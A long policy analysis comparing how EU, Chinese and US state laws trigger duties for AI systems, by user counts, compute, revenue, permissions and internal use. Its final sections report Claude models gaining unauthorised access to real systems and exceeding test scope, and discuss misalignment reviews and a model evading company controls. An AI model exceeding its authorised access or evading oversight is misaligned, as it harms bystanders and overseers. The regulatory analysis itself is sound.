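ChatGPT is also an AI system under the AI Act, and the models behind it have duties of their own. The European Union addressed this overlap in recital 32 of the July 2026 regulation that amended the AI Act. Under the recital, the Commission should have the powers of a market surveillance authority, the body that enforces the Act's rules on systems, when an AI system is a very large platform or search engine or part of one. The Commission's AI Office does this work. These powers cover the system's provider and any deployers in the same corporate group. A bank that builds a loan assistant on OpenAI's model stays under national supervision.

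For these very large services, the DSA's risk assessment, safeguards and audit are the "first point of entry" for assessing the AI. For example, if ChatGPT might make vulnerable teenagers more isolated, OpenAI would first describe that risk and its safeguards under the DSA, and an auditor would check them. The Commission's DSA staff would then examine the report and audit, and could ask the AI Office about any assessment under the AI Act or whether one of that law's bans applies. The AI Office could still investigate later and punish a breach of the AI Act, so a good DSA report does not prove that OpenAI has complied with both laws.

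The recital also limits how the two sets of officials share information. They may use what they obtained under one law to enforce the other only if the company agrees. If OpenAI refuses, the AI Office has to use its own powers to request what it needs, and OpenAI may end up handing over the same documents twice. This rule lets companies be frank with one supervisor without helping the other build a case, but it also lets them slow an investigation down.

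On penalties, the recital cites *ne bis in idem*, the principle that nobody should be punished twice for the same offence. The authorities should take account of fines that a final decision has already imposed on the provider for the same conduct, and keep the total proportionate to the seriousness of the breach. If a company's misconduct deserved €400 million in total and it had already received a final fine of €300 million under the DSA, the AI Office could fine it roughly another €100 million. Deciding what counts as the same conduct is hard. Failing to assess a risk to teenagers and failing to report a death are different breaches, even if both concern the same child.

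### China's much lower thresholds

China's rules for AI that imitates a human companion took effect on 15 July 2026. They apply to services for the public that simulate a person's character, way of thinking and communication style to provide continuing emotional interaction. According to Latham & Watkins' *China Introduces Rules for AI Companion and Emotional Interaction Services* (2026), the rules exclude customer service, factual question-answering, work assistants, education and research, as long as they involve no such interaction.

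A provider must carry out a safety assessment and send it to the provincial internet regulator when it launches a service or adds a companion feature, when new technology changes the service significantly, and when the service reaches 1 million registered users or 100,000 monthly active users. It must also carry out an assessment if there is a risk to national security or the public interest, or if the regulator demands one, according to *人工知能擬人化インタラクティブサービス管理暫定弁法* (2026), a translation of the full text by the Japanese law firm City-Yuwa.

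The December 2025 draft, which Huanqiu reproduced, had the same user thresholds. It also required an assessment if a service might harm individuals' rights or lacked safety measures. The final list of triggers omits both, so a risk to a few users is less likely to trigger a new assessment on its own.

| | EU rules for very large services | China's rules for companion services |
|---|---|---|
| Kind of service | Online platforms and search engines | Continuing emotional interaction |
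| User threshold | 45 million a month | 100,000 a month or 1 million registered |
| Duties below the threshold | General DSA duties | Safety assessment at launch and all the daily duties |
| Effect of reaching it | Designation, then extra duties after four months | A new safety assessment |
| Maximum fine | 6% of worldwide turnover | 200,000 yuan (about $30,000) |

The EU threshold is about one in ten of the population, while China's lower threshold is about one in 14,000. China's threshold also serves a different purpose. Every companion service must be assessed at launch, and reaching the threshold triggers another assessment once the service has real users. The assessment must cover how many people use the service, for how long and at what ages, so it measures exposure more fully than a headcount does.

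The small fines would not deter a large company, but the authorities can also order it to stop the service. App stores must check that an app has completed its assessment before listing it, which gives even a tiny provider a strong reason to comply.

Some of the daily duties could cause harm at scale. If a user shows clear signs of suicidal intent, the provider must step in and promptly contact a guardian or emergency contact. That could save lives, but if an app with a million weekly users wrongly flagged one in a thousand, it would alarm 1,000 families a week and reveal private conversations to people the user may be afraid of. Providers should apply a much stricter check before contacting a family than before showing a helpline number.

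The list of exclusions leaves it unclear whether a general assistant is covered. Its provider may sell it as a work tool while some users treat it as a friend, as OpenAI's figures on emotional attachment suggest. A rule based on what the service offers could leave these users unprotected, even though they might suffer the same harm as users of a companion app.

### Slow decisions and sudden duties

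The DSA's user figure is a six-month average, so a company can't easily lower it by shedding users for a few days, as banks do with derivatives at the end of the year. But an average lags behind growth. If a new AI search service had 5 million users in its first month and then 10, 20, 35, 55 and 80 million, its average would be 34 million. It could truthfully report that it was below the threshold when it already had 80 million users. Unless the Commission asked for newer figures, the next report would come six months later. If the decision then took as long as ChatGPT's, and the company had the usual four months to comply, the duties would begin about 20 months after the first report.

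Enforcement takes even longer. According to PPC Land, the Commission designated the shopping site Temu in May 2024 and fined it €200 million in May 2026 for failing to properly assess the risks of illegal products. At that pace, a first fine for ChatGPT would come in the second half of 2028, after the product had changed many times.

Classification will probably be faster next time, because the Commission has now decided that a chatbot with web search can be a search engine. A deadline for designating a service after it reports 45 million users would also help. The law sets a deadline for the company to comply but none for the Commission to decide.

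With a single high threshold, a small change in user numbers can also add or remove several duties at once. Roblox, a games platform with many young users, reported 46.6 million users in the EU, and the Commission designated it on the same day as ChatGPT. If Roblox lost 4 per cent of those users and stayed below 45 million for a year, the Commission would end the designation and the yearly risk assessment and audit would no longer be compulsory, though the danger to the remaining children would hardly have changed. The Commission ended Stripchat's designation in May 2025, and the extra duties stopped four months later. Services below the threshold still have the DSA's general duties, such as handling complaints if they are platforms, but a gradual scale would suit them better. A company might have to complete a short risk assessment at 5 million users, outside tests at 15 million and the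 full audit at 45 million.

Even that would leave out services that the DSA does not classify as platforms or search engines. A companion app that answers only from its model neither searches websites nor publishes its users' messages, so it could reach 100 million Europeans without meeting either definition. A much smaller chatbot inside a designated social network, however, comes under that network's risk assessment. The Commission is already investigating Grok, the chatbot on the social network X, on this basis.

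Small companion apps may also attract the people most at risk. Suppose one has 2 million users in the EU, and 3 per cent of them, or 60,000 people, discuss suicidal plans in a given week. That rate is twenty times OpenAI's estimate for ChatGPT. A general chatbot with ChatGPT's estimated rate would need 40 million weekly users to reach the same number.

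## American frontier laws that combine training compute with company revenue

California, New York and Illinois have passed laws for developers of the most advanced models. Each law sets a compute threshold and a revenue threshold, and none uses the number of users as a trigger. A developer above only the compute threshold has a few duties, while one above both has many more. For most breaches, the state can fine only developers above both thresholds.

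### California's two lines

California's SB 53 became law in September 2025 and took effect in January 2026. The text in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), an unofficial copy, defines a frontier model as a broadly trained, general-purpose model that took more than 10²⁶ operations to train, including later fine-tuning and other substantial changes. That is ten times the EU's threshold for systemic-risk models. By the usual rule of thumb, a model with 500 billion parameters would need more than 33 trillion tokens of training data to exceed California's threshold.

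A company becomes a frontier developer when it starts to train a frontier model. It is a *large* frontier developer if it and its affiliates also had gross revenues above $500 million in the previous calendar year.

| Duty or penalty in California | All frontier developers | Large ones only |
|---|---|---|
| Publish basic facts about each new model, such as its intended uses | ✓ | |
| Report critical safety incidents within 15 days, or within 24 hours if someone's life is in imminent danger | ✓ | |
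| Make no misleading statements about catastrophic risk | ✓ | |
| Not retaliate against safety staff who report serious dangers | ✓ | |
| Publish a safety framework, follow it and review it every year | | ✓ |
| Publish summaries of risk assessments with each new model | | ✓ |
| Send the state summaries of risks from internal use | | ✓ |
| Give safety staff an anonymous way to raise concerns | | ✓ |
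| Fines of up to $1 million per violation | | ✓ |

In the framework, the developer has to explain how it decides that a model's capabilities are dangerous, what safeguards it then applies and how it protects unreleased models against theft. California does not set the danger levels or approve the document. The state can fine a large developer that breaks its own framework, which gives the developer a reason to promise little.

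A smaller frontier developer that conceals a deadly incident breaks the law, but SB 53 sets no fine for doing so (last row). Staff can still sue if the company punishes them for speaking up.

The law covers only catastrophic risk, meaning a risk that one incident will kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or destroy more than $1 billion of property. The incident must also involve the model giving expert-level help with a weapon of mass destruction, carrying out a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or escaping its developer's or user's control. A frontier model's wrong advice about a medicine would probably fall outside the definition even if it killed 200 people, because giving bad medical advice is not one of those three acts.

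California's lawmakers knew that the compute and revenue thresholds would leave gaps. They wrote in the law's findings that models from smaller companies, or from behind the frontier, may pose significant catastrophic risk in the future and need further legislation. The state's Department of Technology must therefore review the definitions every year, starting by 1 January 2027. It must consider whether a company can tell before training that the law will apply to it, and whether outsiders can check. But the department can only recommend new figures to the legislature. Arnold and Bernardo (2025), in *Draft Report of the Joint California Policy Working Group*, had urged lawmakers to make definitions quick and easy to update, because otherwise a law may soon stop covering the systems it was written for.

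### New York and Illinois use the same figures

New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect on 1 January 2027, originally had no revenue threshold. MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)* reports that a model originally counted as a frontier model if its training used more than 10²⁶ operations and cost more than $100 million in compute. According to an article on JD Supra, a site that publishes law firms' commentary, the earlier text also covered a smaller model trained on a larger one's output to gain similar capabilities, if the compute cost more than $5 million.

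Lawmakers then replaced these tests with California's. The final text, printed as bill S. 8828 (New York State Senate, 2026), has the same two thresholds and does not mention models trained on another model's output. Under the old wording, a start-up with no revenue that had spent $150 million on compute could have counted as a large developer. It now has only the short list of duties. A company that spends $8 million to copy a frontier model's skills into a small one has no duties under the Act, unless training the small model itself takes more than 10²⁶ operations.

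Illinois lawmakers passed SB 315, the *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, in 2026. The enacted text uses the same two figures for training compute and company revenue.

| | California | New York | Illinois |
|---|---|---|---|
| Compute line | More than 10²⁶ operations | Same | Same |
| Revenue line for large developers | More than $500 million | Same | Same |
| Deadline for most incident reports | 15 days | 72 hours | 72 hours |
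| Registration of large developers | None | Every two years, from 2027 | Every year, from 2027 |
| Safety framework required from | 2026 | 2027 | 2028 |
| Independent audit | None | None | Every year, from 2028 |
| Maximum fine | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations |

The Illinois fines come from the Illinois General Assembly's "engrossed" version of the bill, which predates the enacted text. They apply only to large developers, as do the other two states' penalties for developers that fail to file reports or follow their frameworks.

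New York and Illinois also charge large developers a share of the cost of running the scheme. Neither text explains how to calculate the shares, so developers may dispute them, as platforms have disputed the EU's supervision fee. Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act* points out that New York's law, unlike California's, exempts universities engaged in academic research. New York's law also lacks California's protections for whistleblowers. However, its duties could grow without a new law. *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (Pozza, Scott and White, 2026) reports that a new office in the state's Department of Financial Services can write detailed rules, and the Act lets that office consider additional reporting requirements.

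Of the three states, only Illinois requires independent audits, which Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) calls the most significant difference between their laws. From 2028, or 90 days after it first qualifies, a large developer must hire an outside auditor each year. The auditor and developer may not have a financial interest in each other, and the fee may not depend on the result. The auditor gets access to unredacted documents and reports on whether the developer has substantially complied. The developer then has 30 days to publish a summary and a redacted copy of the report.

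This audit checks compliance, so it would not necessarily reveal that a model is dangerous. If a developer's framework calls for two days of tests for biological risks, an auditor can confirm that the tests took place, but the law does not require the auditor to judge whether two days were enough. Even so, an outsider will check a developer's statements about its own conduct, a job the other two states leave to their officials and to whistleblowers.

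The texts also differ slightly on who counts as a developer. In California and New York, the company itself must have used, or intend to use, more than 10²⁶ operations. A start-up that downloads a frontier model and fine-tunes it with a thousandth of that amount is clearly not covered. Illinois's definition lacks this wording and covers anyone who "trains" a frontier model using enough compute. An official there could try to count the original developer's operations toward the start-up's total, although the courts would probably interpret the three laws the same way.

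### What the revenue line measures

Revenue could stand for three things in these laws, the first of which is ability to pay. A company with $500 million in annual revenue can afford lawyers, testers and an auditor. But gross revenue is a rough guide to what a company can afford, because it leaves out costs and investment. A developer that takes in $600 million and loses $4 billion counts as large under these laws, while one with no sales and $5 billion from investors does not.

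Revenue also reflects the overall size of the business, because the laws count all of a developer's revenue and that of its affiliates. An oil company that trains a frontier model therefore counts as a large developer from the first day because of its oil revenue. Including affiliates also stops a developer from avoiding the revenue threshold by putting its models in one company and its sales in another.

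Revenue rises with deployment but is only a rough measure of it. At $20 a month, about 2.1 million subscribers bring in $500 million a year. Ten corporate customers paying $60 million a year each bring in $600 million, while a free app with 100 million users and no advertising brings in nothing. A developer's revenue alone therefore doesn't show whether ten customers or millions depend on its model, how sensitive their data are, or whether the model's mistakes can be reversed.

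The revenue figure is also out of date when a company grows fast. A start-up that releases its first frontier model in January 2027 and takes in $3 billion that year would not become a large developer until January 2028, because the laws use revenue from the previous calendar year. The EU's user averages for platforms have a similar delay.

### Three companies

Three hypothetical organizations illustrate what the combination covers. A drug manufacturer with $30 billion in revenue trains a chemistry and biology model with 2 × 10²⁶ operations and offers it to 200 partner laboratories. A non-profit laboratory takes in $20 million a year and trains a model with 1.5 × 10²⁶ operations on donated computers. It publishes the weights, and 30 million people use the model through other companies' websites. An insurer with $60 billion in revenue trains no models but uses one it bought to decide 40 million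 claims a year.

| | Drug manufacturer | Non-profit laboratory | Insurer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Above the compute line | Yes | Yes | No |
| Above the revenue line | Yes | No | Yes |
| Exposure | 200 laboratories | 30 million users | 40 million decisions a year |
| Duties under the three laws | All | The short list | None |

The drug manufacturer has the heaviest duties even though it has the fewest users. This makes sense for a law about catastrophes, since one researcher could misuse a model that is good enough at biology. But the manufacturer's revenue does not affect that danger. A company with the same model and the same 200 laboratories but less revenue would have no duty to publish a framework.

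The laboratory is the most worrying of the three, because the revenue threshold gives it lighter duties even though its release is the hardest to undo. It has to publish basic facts about its model and report serious incidents, but it faces no fine if it ignores its duties. None of the three states requires it to publish an assessment of catastrophic risk before it releases the weights, and it cannot recall the copies if it later discovers a danger. The companies that host the model are not frontier developers, because they did not train it.

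The insurer affects the most people, but it has no duties under these laws, whatever its revenue, because its software falls below the compute threshold. If its software wrongly rejected 1 per cent of claims, that would be 400,000 a year.

### Regulating the developer instead of the model

In their 2025 paper for the Carnegie Endowment, a think tank, Ball and Ramakrishnan go further than the three states and propose a main trigger that doesn't depend on the model. Their sample wording would cover any company that spent more than $1 billion on advanced AI research and development in the previous calendar year, or plans to in the current one. The figure is only an illustration.

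They argue in part that compute thresholds have already missed capable models. SB 1047, a California bill that the governor vetoed in 2024, also set its threshold at 10²⁶ operations. OpenAI's small reasoning model o1-mini, released that September, almost certainly fell below it but did better than many frontier models at coding. A developer could also run dozens of small models together as one system, with none of them near the threshold. Lawmakers would have to decide whether failed training runs count and how to treat a model that keeps learning after release. If states answered these questions differently, the same model could count as a frontier model in one state but not in another.

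A more basic argument is that some dangers come from the company as a whole. A thief might steal a secret training method, or a disloyal employee might sabotage the firm's safety systems. Two models could be harmless separately and dangerous together, for example if one is a skilled agent without secret data on pathogens and the other is a weak model with that data. Ball and Ramakrishnan compare AI developers with banks, where a failure in a firm's processes can suddenly make a safe product risky. Regulators can approve drugs one at a time, by contrast, because a drug does not usually change after it leaves the factory.

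Regulating the company also avoids arguments about what counts as a new model. Developers adjust their models constantly, and under SB 53 they must decide which changes are substantial enough to require a new report. Ball and Ramakrishnan propose that developers report at regular intervals on any major new capability in any of their models, with an extra report before especially risky decisions. They also warn against using dangerous capabilities as the trigger for regulation, because a developer could then avoid it by not looking for them.

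They consider two objections. The first is that a company might split its research among subsidiaries to stay below the spending line. They reply that courts and regulators already know how to treat related companies as one, and that the trick would be obvious because so few firms work at the frontier (five to ten in the United States, by their estimate). The second is that dangerous abilities may spread to developers far behind the frontier. They admit they have no very good answer to this, and suggest investing heavily in making critical infrastructure more resilient.

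Arnold and Bernardo argue that the special problems of advanced models come from the models themselves and not from their developers, who vary a great deal. They think training compute still tracks risk more closely than any fact about a company does, because a model trained with more compute usually performs better for any given amount of compute used to answer. They would use training compute as a first filter and then test capability. For small firms, they suggest lighter tiers of duties, such as some reporting without the full evaluations, which is close to what California adopted.

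The three invented companies support their objection. If the drug manufacturer spends $400 million a year on AI research, the $1 billion threshold would exclude it, along with the laboratory and the insurer. But a spending threshold can apply earlier than a revenue threshold, because a developer has to spend money before it has a dangerous model and usually earns revenue afterwards. A start-up that spends $3 billion of its investors' money before its first sale would be covered under the Carnegie proposal but would have only the short list of duties in California.

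In their Carnegie paper, Ball and Ramakrishnan accept that a mixed trigger could be a reasonable intermediate step. The state laws roughly take this approach. Their trigger combines a model's training compute with its developer's revenue, and the framework they require must cover the company's internal governance as well as its models. The list of required topics includes protecting unreleased weights but does not mention secret training methods, whose theft is one of Ball and Ramakrishnan's main worries.

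### The investors' case for revenue

The venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz wants revenue to decide whether a company has such duties at all, a position Appenzeller and Perault (2025) defend on its website in *To Help AI Startups Compete, Use Revenue-based Thresholds*. The firm invests in start-ups and would gain if they escaped regulation, so its preference for a high threshold is unsurprising, but its arguments still need an answer.

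The best of these arguments is about how developers now build models. One company may do the initial training, a second the fine-tuning, and a third may combine the result with another model. Appenzeller and Perault give the example of a small model that the Chinese company DeepSeek made by training Meta's Llama on reasoning examples from its own larger model. They estimate that the final training run cost less than $1,000, while all the research behind it at both companies cost close to $1 billion. The model could therefore fall above or below a cost threshold, depending on which costs the law counts. Revenue, by contrast, appears in a company's accounts, and a company with revenue can pay for compliance.

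This is a strong argument against cost as a trigger, but it is weaker against the California and New York laws, because their definitions count only what the developer itself used.

A threshold's level matters as much as its type. Appenzeller and Perault think a proposed $5 million threshold in Colorado would cover too many start-ups. They are more comfortable with a Texas legislator's figure of $100 billion, which is 200 times California's.

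They also argue that regulation should follow market success because it should address how people use AI, not how companies build it. Most harms to consumers do tend to grow with market success. But a model can be dangerous before it earns any revenue. A start-up could train a model in spring that helps people make pathogens, publish the weights in summer and make its first sale the next year. The restricted research model with fifty users might never bring in $500 million, even if each user paid $1 million a year.

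Even a company with little revenue needs a lot of money to train a model above the compute threshold. If a chip performs 4 × 10¹⁴ useful operations a second and rents for $2 an hour, 10²⁶ operations cost about $140 million. If a safety framework and its tests cost $3 million, they would add about 2 per cent. This argument will weaken as chips get cheaper, but for now it suggests that a developer able to train such a model can usually afford to assess it. Revenue is a better basis for deciding who should pay registration fees or for a yearly audit.

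The same dispute has reached Congress. The FRONTIER Act, as introduced in July 2026, would vary duties with the size of the developer, according to Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (2026). 24/7 Wall St.'s *Anthropic's AI Safety Bill Reaches Beyond Big Tech, Sacks Warns* (2026) reports that a different draft bill, circulating in October, would set a compute threshold of 10²⁵ operations, which the investor David Sacks says would eventually include start-ups.

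### Leaving deployers to other laws

JD Supra's *From Transparency to Oversight* observes that the RAISE Act does not regulate deployers or ordinary users as a separate class, and the same is true of the other two laws. Under all three laws, deploying a model means that its developer makes it available to others. An insurer, hospital, bank or employer that uses someone else's model has no duties under them, however many people it affects.

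The main argument for this is that other laws already cover what those organisations do. All three state laws leave duties under other legislation in place, so an insurer that wrongly rejects claims still answers to insurance regulators, and a bank that discriminates still breaks fair-lending law. Arnold and Bernardo add that a policy on algorithmic discrimination concerns different systems and companies from one on cybersecurity threats, which is a good reason to write separate laws with separate triggers.

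A general law on AI use can also become very broad. Ball and Ramakrishnan examine HB 1709, a Texas bill that legislators seriously considered until March 2025. It would have required risk plans and impact assessments for AI systems that could materially affect someone's access to jobs, loans, healthcare and other services. Because the bill counted the small decisions that lead up to a large one, an employer might have needed an assessment just to advertise a job on social media, where an algorithm decides who sees the ad. It would also have required deployers to answer technical questions that even AI researchers find hard.

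However, the bill's drafters chose to make it that broad. The EU's exemption for minor tasks shows that lawmakers can regulate important uses without covering every job advertisement. Sector law also works best where there is a regulator with suitable powers. An insurance regulator can order an insurer to reopen rejected claims, but it may have no authority over the developer whose model caused the errors. Nobody licenses the household chatbot, which is not a bank, a welfare office or a doctor. Consumer law would still forbid the company that owns it to deceive people about what it can do, but authorities usually enforce that law only after someone complains, and a user who missed a benefit because of a wrong answer may never learn that the answer was wrong.

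## Powerful models with few or no outside users

On 30 November 2026 Anthropic published four papers on the mathematics of encryption, which it had produced with unreleased versions of its model Claude. A rule based on the number of users would have placed no duties on Anthropic for those models, because nobody outside the company was using them as a product. Yet the papers concern encryption that governments and companies around the world are now installing.

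### What the lattice papers found

A large quantum computer, if anyone builds one, could break much of the encryption in use today. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) has therefore chosen replacements, including ML-KEM, which lets two computers agree on a secret key, and ML-DSA, which signs documents and software. Both rely on lattices, which are regular grids of points in hundreds of dimensions. Some questions about a lattice, such as which grid point lies nearest to a given position, seem extremely hard to answer. To save time and space, the two standards use "structured" lattices, made of blocks with a repeating algebraic pattern.

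Anthropic's main result is a quantum algorithm that exploits this pattern. Twenty-one cryptographers from universities and industry had formed a panel, the Cryptography Incident Review Group (CIRG), to review such discoveries. According to CIRG's *Initial Assessment of Anthropic’s Findings on Lattice Cryptography* (2026), the number of steps for a fixed number of blocks of size n grows roughly as

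n^(c × log₂ n)

where c is a constant. With blocks of size 256 this comes to 2^(64c) steps, and with blocks of size 512 to 2^(81c). Doubling the block size therefore raises the exponent by about 27 per cent, when cryptographers would have expected it to roughly double.

The attack is still useless in practice. Against the smallest versions of the two standards, it would need far more than 2¹⁰⁰⁰ quantum operations, vastly more than the best earlier attacks, which are already out of reach. The standards also keep the block size at 256 and gain security by adding blocks, so the slower growth does not apply to them directly. CIRG expects others to improve the attack soon but does not know whether the improvements will ever threaten real systems. It recommends continuing the move to the new standards, at the highest security level each application can support.

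NIST (2026) assessed the results and remains confident in its standards. Just before the release, the computer scientist Aaronson (2026) concluded in *Now It Can Be Told* that the structured problems can no longer count as hard for quantum computers. The two views are compatible, since Aaronson was writing about what happens as lattices grow and NIST about the sizes people use. The other three papers helped defenders by strengthening confidence in a slower kind of encryption that may be harder to attack, according to *Anthropic's quantum research is a reason to pay attention* (Otto, 2026).

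If the attack had been practical, it would have endangered everyone who relies on the two standards, whether five people or five million had access to the model. Anyone who reads a published method can also use it without the model that found it. The number of people using a model therefore doesn't indicate, even roughly, how serious the consequences of such a result would be.

In a joint statement the same week, on 5 December, Anthropic and OpenAI disclosed a more worrying discovery (Anthropic, 2026). Researchers at the two companies, also testing unreleased models, had separately found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that now protects the internet. These weaknesses are unrelated to the lattice papers, and the companies have not named the algorithms. *Feds* (Matishak and Martin, 2026) reports that US agencies see no "immediate and widespread threat".

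The US government has already responded with something close to a capability trigger. *US NSA weighing restrictions on AI-powered cryptography work* (Geo News, 2026), a Reuters story based on two unnamed sources, reports that Google, OpenAI and Anthropic paused AI-powered cryptography research at the request of the National Security Agency (NSA), the US code-breaking agency. The NSA is considering rules that would require security clearances for sensitive work and let it see significant findings first. The reported proposals do not depend on how many people use a model.

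A pause may not be the right duty. The security researcher Soghoian (2026), in *Silence at NIST, Panic on X*, calls it unwise and expects it to fail, and he told Reuters that foreign companies would do the research instead. Anthropic and OpenAI argue that finding weaknesses early gives defenders time to act. That is a good reason to let the research continue, and an equally good reason to impose strict duties to guard the findings and report them quickly.

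### A model released only to selected organisations

In April 2026 Anthropic withheld another model, Claude Mythos Preview, from general release and gave access only to selected organisations. According to Quantum Zeitgeist's *Anthropic’s Mythos Model Surfaces 2,000 New Vulnerabilities Highlighting Quantum Threat*, it did so because the model could identify and potentially exploit serious software weaknesses. Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses* adds that the model could do both autonomously. Criminals can use this skill to break into a program and the organisations that maintain it can use it to repair flaws, so a restricted release gives the maintainers a head start.

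Anthropic's researchers later used the model to attack HAWK, a proposed digital signature scheme also meant to resist quantum computers. Human experts had reviewed HAWK for more than two years before Mythos Preview found a better attack in 60 hours, for about $100,000, according to The Decoder's *Anthropic says its Mythos model found vulnerabilities in cryptographic algorithms*. The researcher in charge was not an expert in lattice cryptography and mostly managed the project. The work was legitimate and put no production system at risk, but a regulator counting users would have recorded one person.

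### When the user count arrives

The usual objection to exposure triggers is that exposure can be measured only after deployment, when it may be too late to catch a danger. Transformer's *Abandon compute thresholds at your peril*, which defends triggers based on training computation, raises this objection to many of the alternatives, including the number of users.

Suppose a developer gives a new model to its own staff in February and starts selling it in June. If the law uses a six-month average of user numbers, the first full figure arrives at the end of November, almost ten months after staff began using the model. Requiring a forecast of user numbers before launch would shorten the delay for the commercial product, but it would not help with internal use, because the developer could truthfully forecast zero outside users for as long as it used the model only internally.

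How much the delay matters depends on the harm. If a chatbot slowly spreads a political bias, a regulator can act after a few months and still prevent most of the damage. Transformer accepts that compute thresholds are poorly suited to problems such as racial bias. But a regulator cannot withdraw a weapon design or an attack method once someone has it.

### Counting permissions and actions instead of users

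Defenders of exposure triggers can reasonably reply that users are only one part of exposure, and the wrong part to count here. For a system that acts by itself, a regulator could look instead at the people it affects, how irreversible its actions are, its permissions (what it can read, change or delete) and how many actions it takes without human approval.

Imagine a cloud company that uses an unreleased model to maintain its servers. Forty engineers give it instructions. Hospitals, shops and a payment network that serve 30 million people run on those servers. A simple scheme might score this agent from 0 to 3 on each of four measures, alongside the household chatbot and the restricted research model:

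| | Household chatbot | Restricted research model | Internal maintenance agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Direct users (not scored) | 10 million | 50 | 40 |
| People affected by ordinary errors | 3 | 0 | 3 |
| Permissions | 0, it only writes answers | 0, it only writes answers | 3, it changes settings and installs software |
| Actions without approval | 0 | 0 | 3, about 50,000 a day |
| Irreversibility of ordinary errors | 2, most losses can be repaid but a wrong medicine may do lasting harm | 0, researchers can repeat a failed experiment | 2, engineers can reverse most changes but not the loss of a backup |
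| Total out of 12 | 5 | 0 | 11 |

The agent has the fewest users and by far the highest score. The scheme also removes much of the timing problem, because the company grants the permissions and so knows them before the agent starts work. For high-scoring agents, the scheme could require a log of every action, an engineer's approval for anything irreversible and a tested way to switch the agent off. If the company lowered the agent's score by removing its power to delete backups, the agent would actually be safer. The OCC's November framework for bank examiners already contains a similar list.

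Recent accidents support the idea that what a model can access matters more than how many users it has. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes four cases in which Claude models gained unauthorised access to other organisations' real systems during security tests. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports that the newer Mythos 5 went beyond the intended scope in 9 of 43 runs of a separate test by Britain's AI Security Institute, affecting real people and organisations. Both sets of tests ran without the safeguards that Anthropic puts on its public models, so the rates are weak evidence about ordinary use, but the incidents show that a model can harm members of the public who are not using it.

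The two sets of incidents would have scored differently. The British testers had deliberately connected the model to the internet, so an accurate score would have included that access. In the other four cases, the models were supposed to be in a simulation with no connection, so they would have scored close to zero on paper, but a configuration error put them online. The accuracy of a permissions score depends on how well the company knows its own systems, so somebody has to test the model's actual access as well as read the list of permissions.

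For some risks, a developer's internal use of a model may be more dangerous than its customers' use. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), which covers its models as of 15 July, considers misalignment, in which a model pursues aims its developer did not intend. For the main forms it examines, the company thinks customers' use is unlikely to cause catastrophic harm compared with its own use. At the time, only Anthropic's staff could use its most capable model.

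### Theft and the single malicious user

The reply fails for the research model, which scores zero. The model can't act on other systems, and its ordinary mistakes only delay a few researchers. It is dangerous because it could give a correct answer to someone who would misuse it. If one of the fifty researchers wanted to make a pathogen, the model wouldn't need any permissions to help, because that person would carry out the steps.

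Theft causes the same difficulty, because the company controls only its own copy of the model. If criminals stole the maintenance agent's model, they could run it without the engineers' approval rules, which would stay on the company's servers. A thief may not even need the model, since cryptographic work worth stealing could be a few pages of mathematics. *The NSA's secret scramble to slow down AI* (VandeHei, 2026) reports that some US intelligence officials feared China could steal the companies' cryptographic work and use it to make progress on breaking encryption.

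One could fix the exposure score by counting everyone the worst user or a thief might harm. The research model would then rise from 0 to 3 on people affected, and to 3 on irreversibility. But assigning those scores requires testing whether the model can help make a pathogen, so the exposure score would include a capability test.

The two systems also call for different duties. Logs and approval rules suit the maintenance agent. For the research model, the most important safeguards are protecting the weights, vetting users and watching for misuse, and most of that work falls to the developer.

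### Legal duties for internal use

California's SB 53 explicitly covers internal use by large developers, meaning those above both its compute and revenue thresholds. These developers must explain in their safety frameworks how they assess and manage catastrophic risk from using their models internally, including the risk that a model gets around the company's controls. They must also review their assessments and safeguards before deciding to use a model extensively in-house. Every three months, or on another reasonable schedule they choose, they must send the state's Office of Emergency Services a summary of any assessment of these risks.

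The public gets much less information. A company doesn't have to publish a report on a model it keeps in-house, and California exempts the internal-use summaries from its public records law.

SB 53 also defines catastrophic risk narrowly. If people used a model's mathematical discovery to break a bank's encryption and steal $5 billion, the law would probably not cover the risk, because people would be in charge of the attack.

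The EU AI Act goes less far. Its duties for general-purpose models fall on companies that place a model on the EU market, and the Act generally excludes research, testing and development before that point. Under Recital 97, the duties should also not apply when a company uses its own model for purely internal processes that are not essential to a product or service for others and do not affect people's rights. A developer could therefore train a model with far more computation than the level at which the EU presumes systemic risk, use it for a year of internal research, and have none of the duties for systemic-risk models.

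The exclusion is narrower than it looks. The maintenance agent keeps customers' services running, so its developer would struggle to argue that the work isn't essential to a service for others. For models already on the market, the duty to assess systemic risks includes risks from their development. An internal version of a commercial product is probably covered too, if both come from the same initial training run. The clearest gap is a model from an entirely new training run, which is often the developer's most capable model.

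### Why the risk was low

In October, METR, an organisation that evaluates advanced AI models, reviewed Anthropic's claim that the risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment was low. In *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) said their best guess was that the claim was correct, mainly because the models' capabilities were limited rather than because of safeguards or alignment training. They called the company's report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that its methods would detect a higher risk. The review was fairly light and relied only on Anthropic's internal version of the report, so a closer look might have found stronger or weaker safeguards.

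If the judgement is right, the reassurance lasts only until models become substantially more capable, which can happen with the same forty engineers and the same permissions. If the company replaced the maintenance agent's model with a much stronger one, the exposure score would stay at 11, even though the main reason for thinking the old model safe would no longer hold. A rule for internal agents therefore also needs a capability trigger that requires a new assessment before a much stronger model gets the old one's access. If METR had found that safeguards were keeping the risk low, it would make more sense to tie new assessments to changes in permissions or monitoring.

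METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (November 2026) covers the danger that AI speeds up AI research. METR again agreed that the catastrophic risk from the July models was low, but thought it plausible that the models had already crossed Anthropic's early-warning threshold.

Capability triggers have their own measurement problem. Cotra (2026), in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, argues that there are no settled methods for measuring whether a powerful system might try to undermine human control, and that it is hard to put a confident upper limit on the risk even a few months ahead. A test result from July may be a poor guide to the risk in December. This favours setting thresholds well below the dangerous level and retesting at fixed intervals, even when nobody has noticed a jump in ability.

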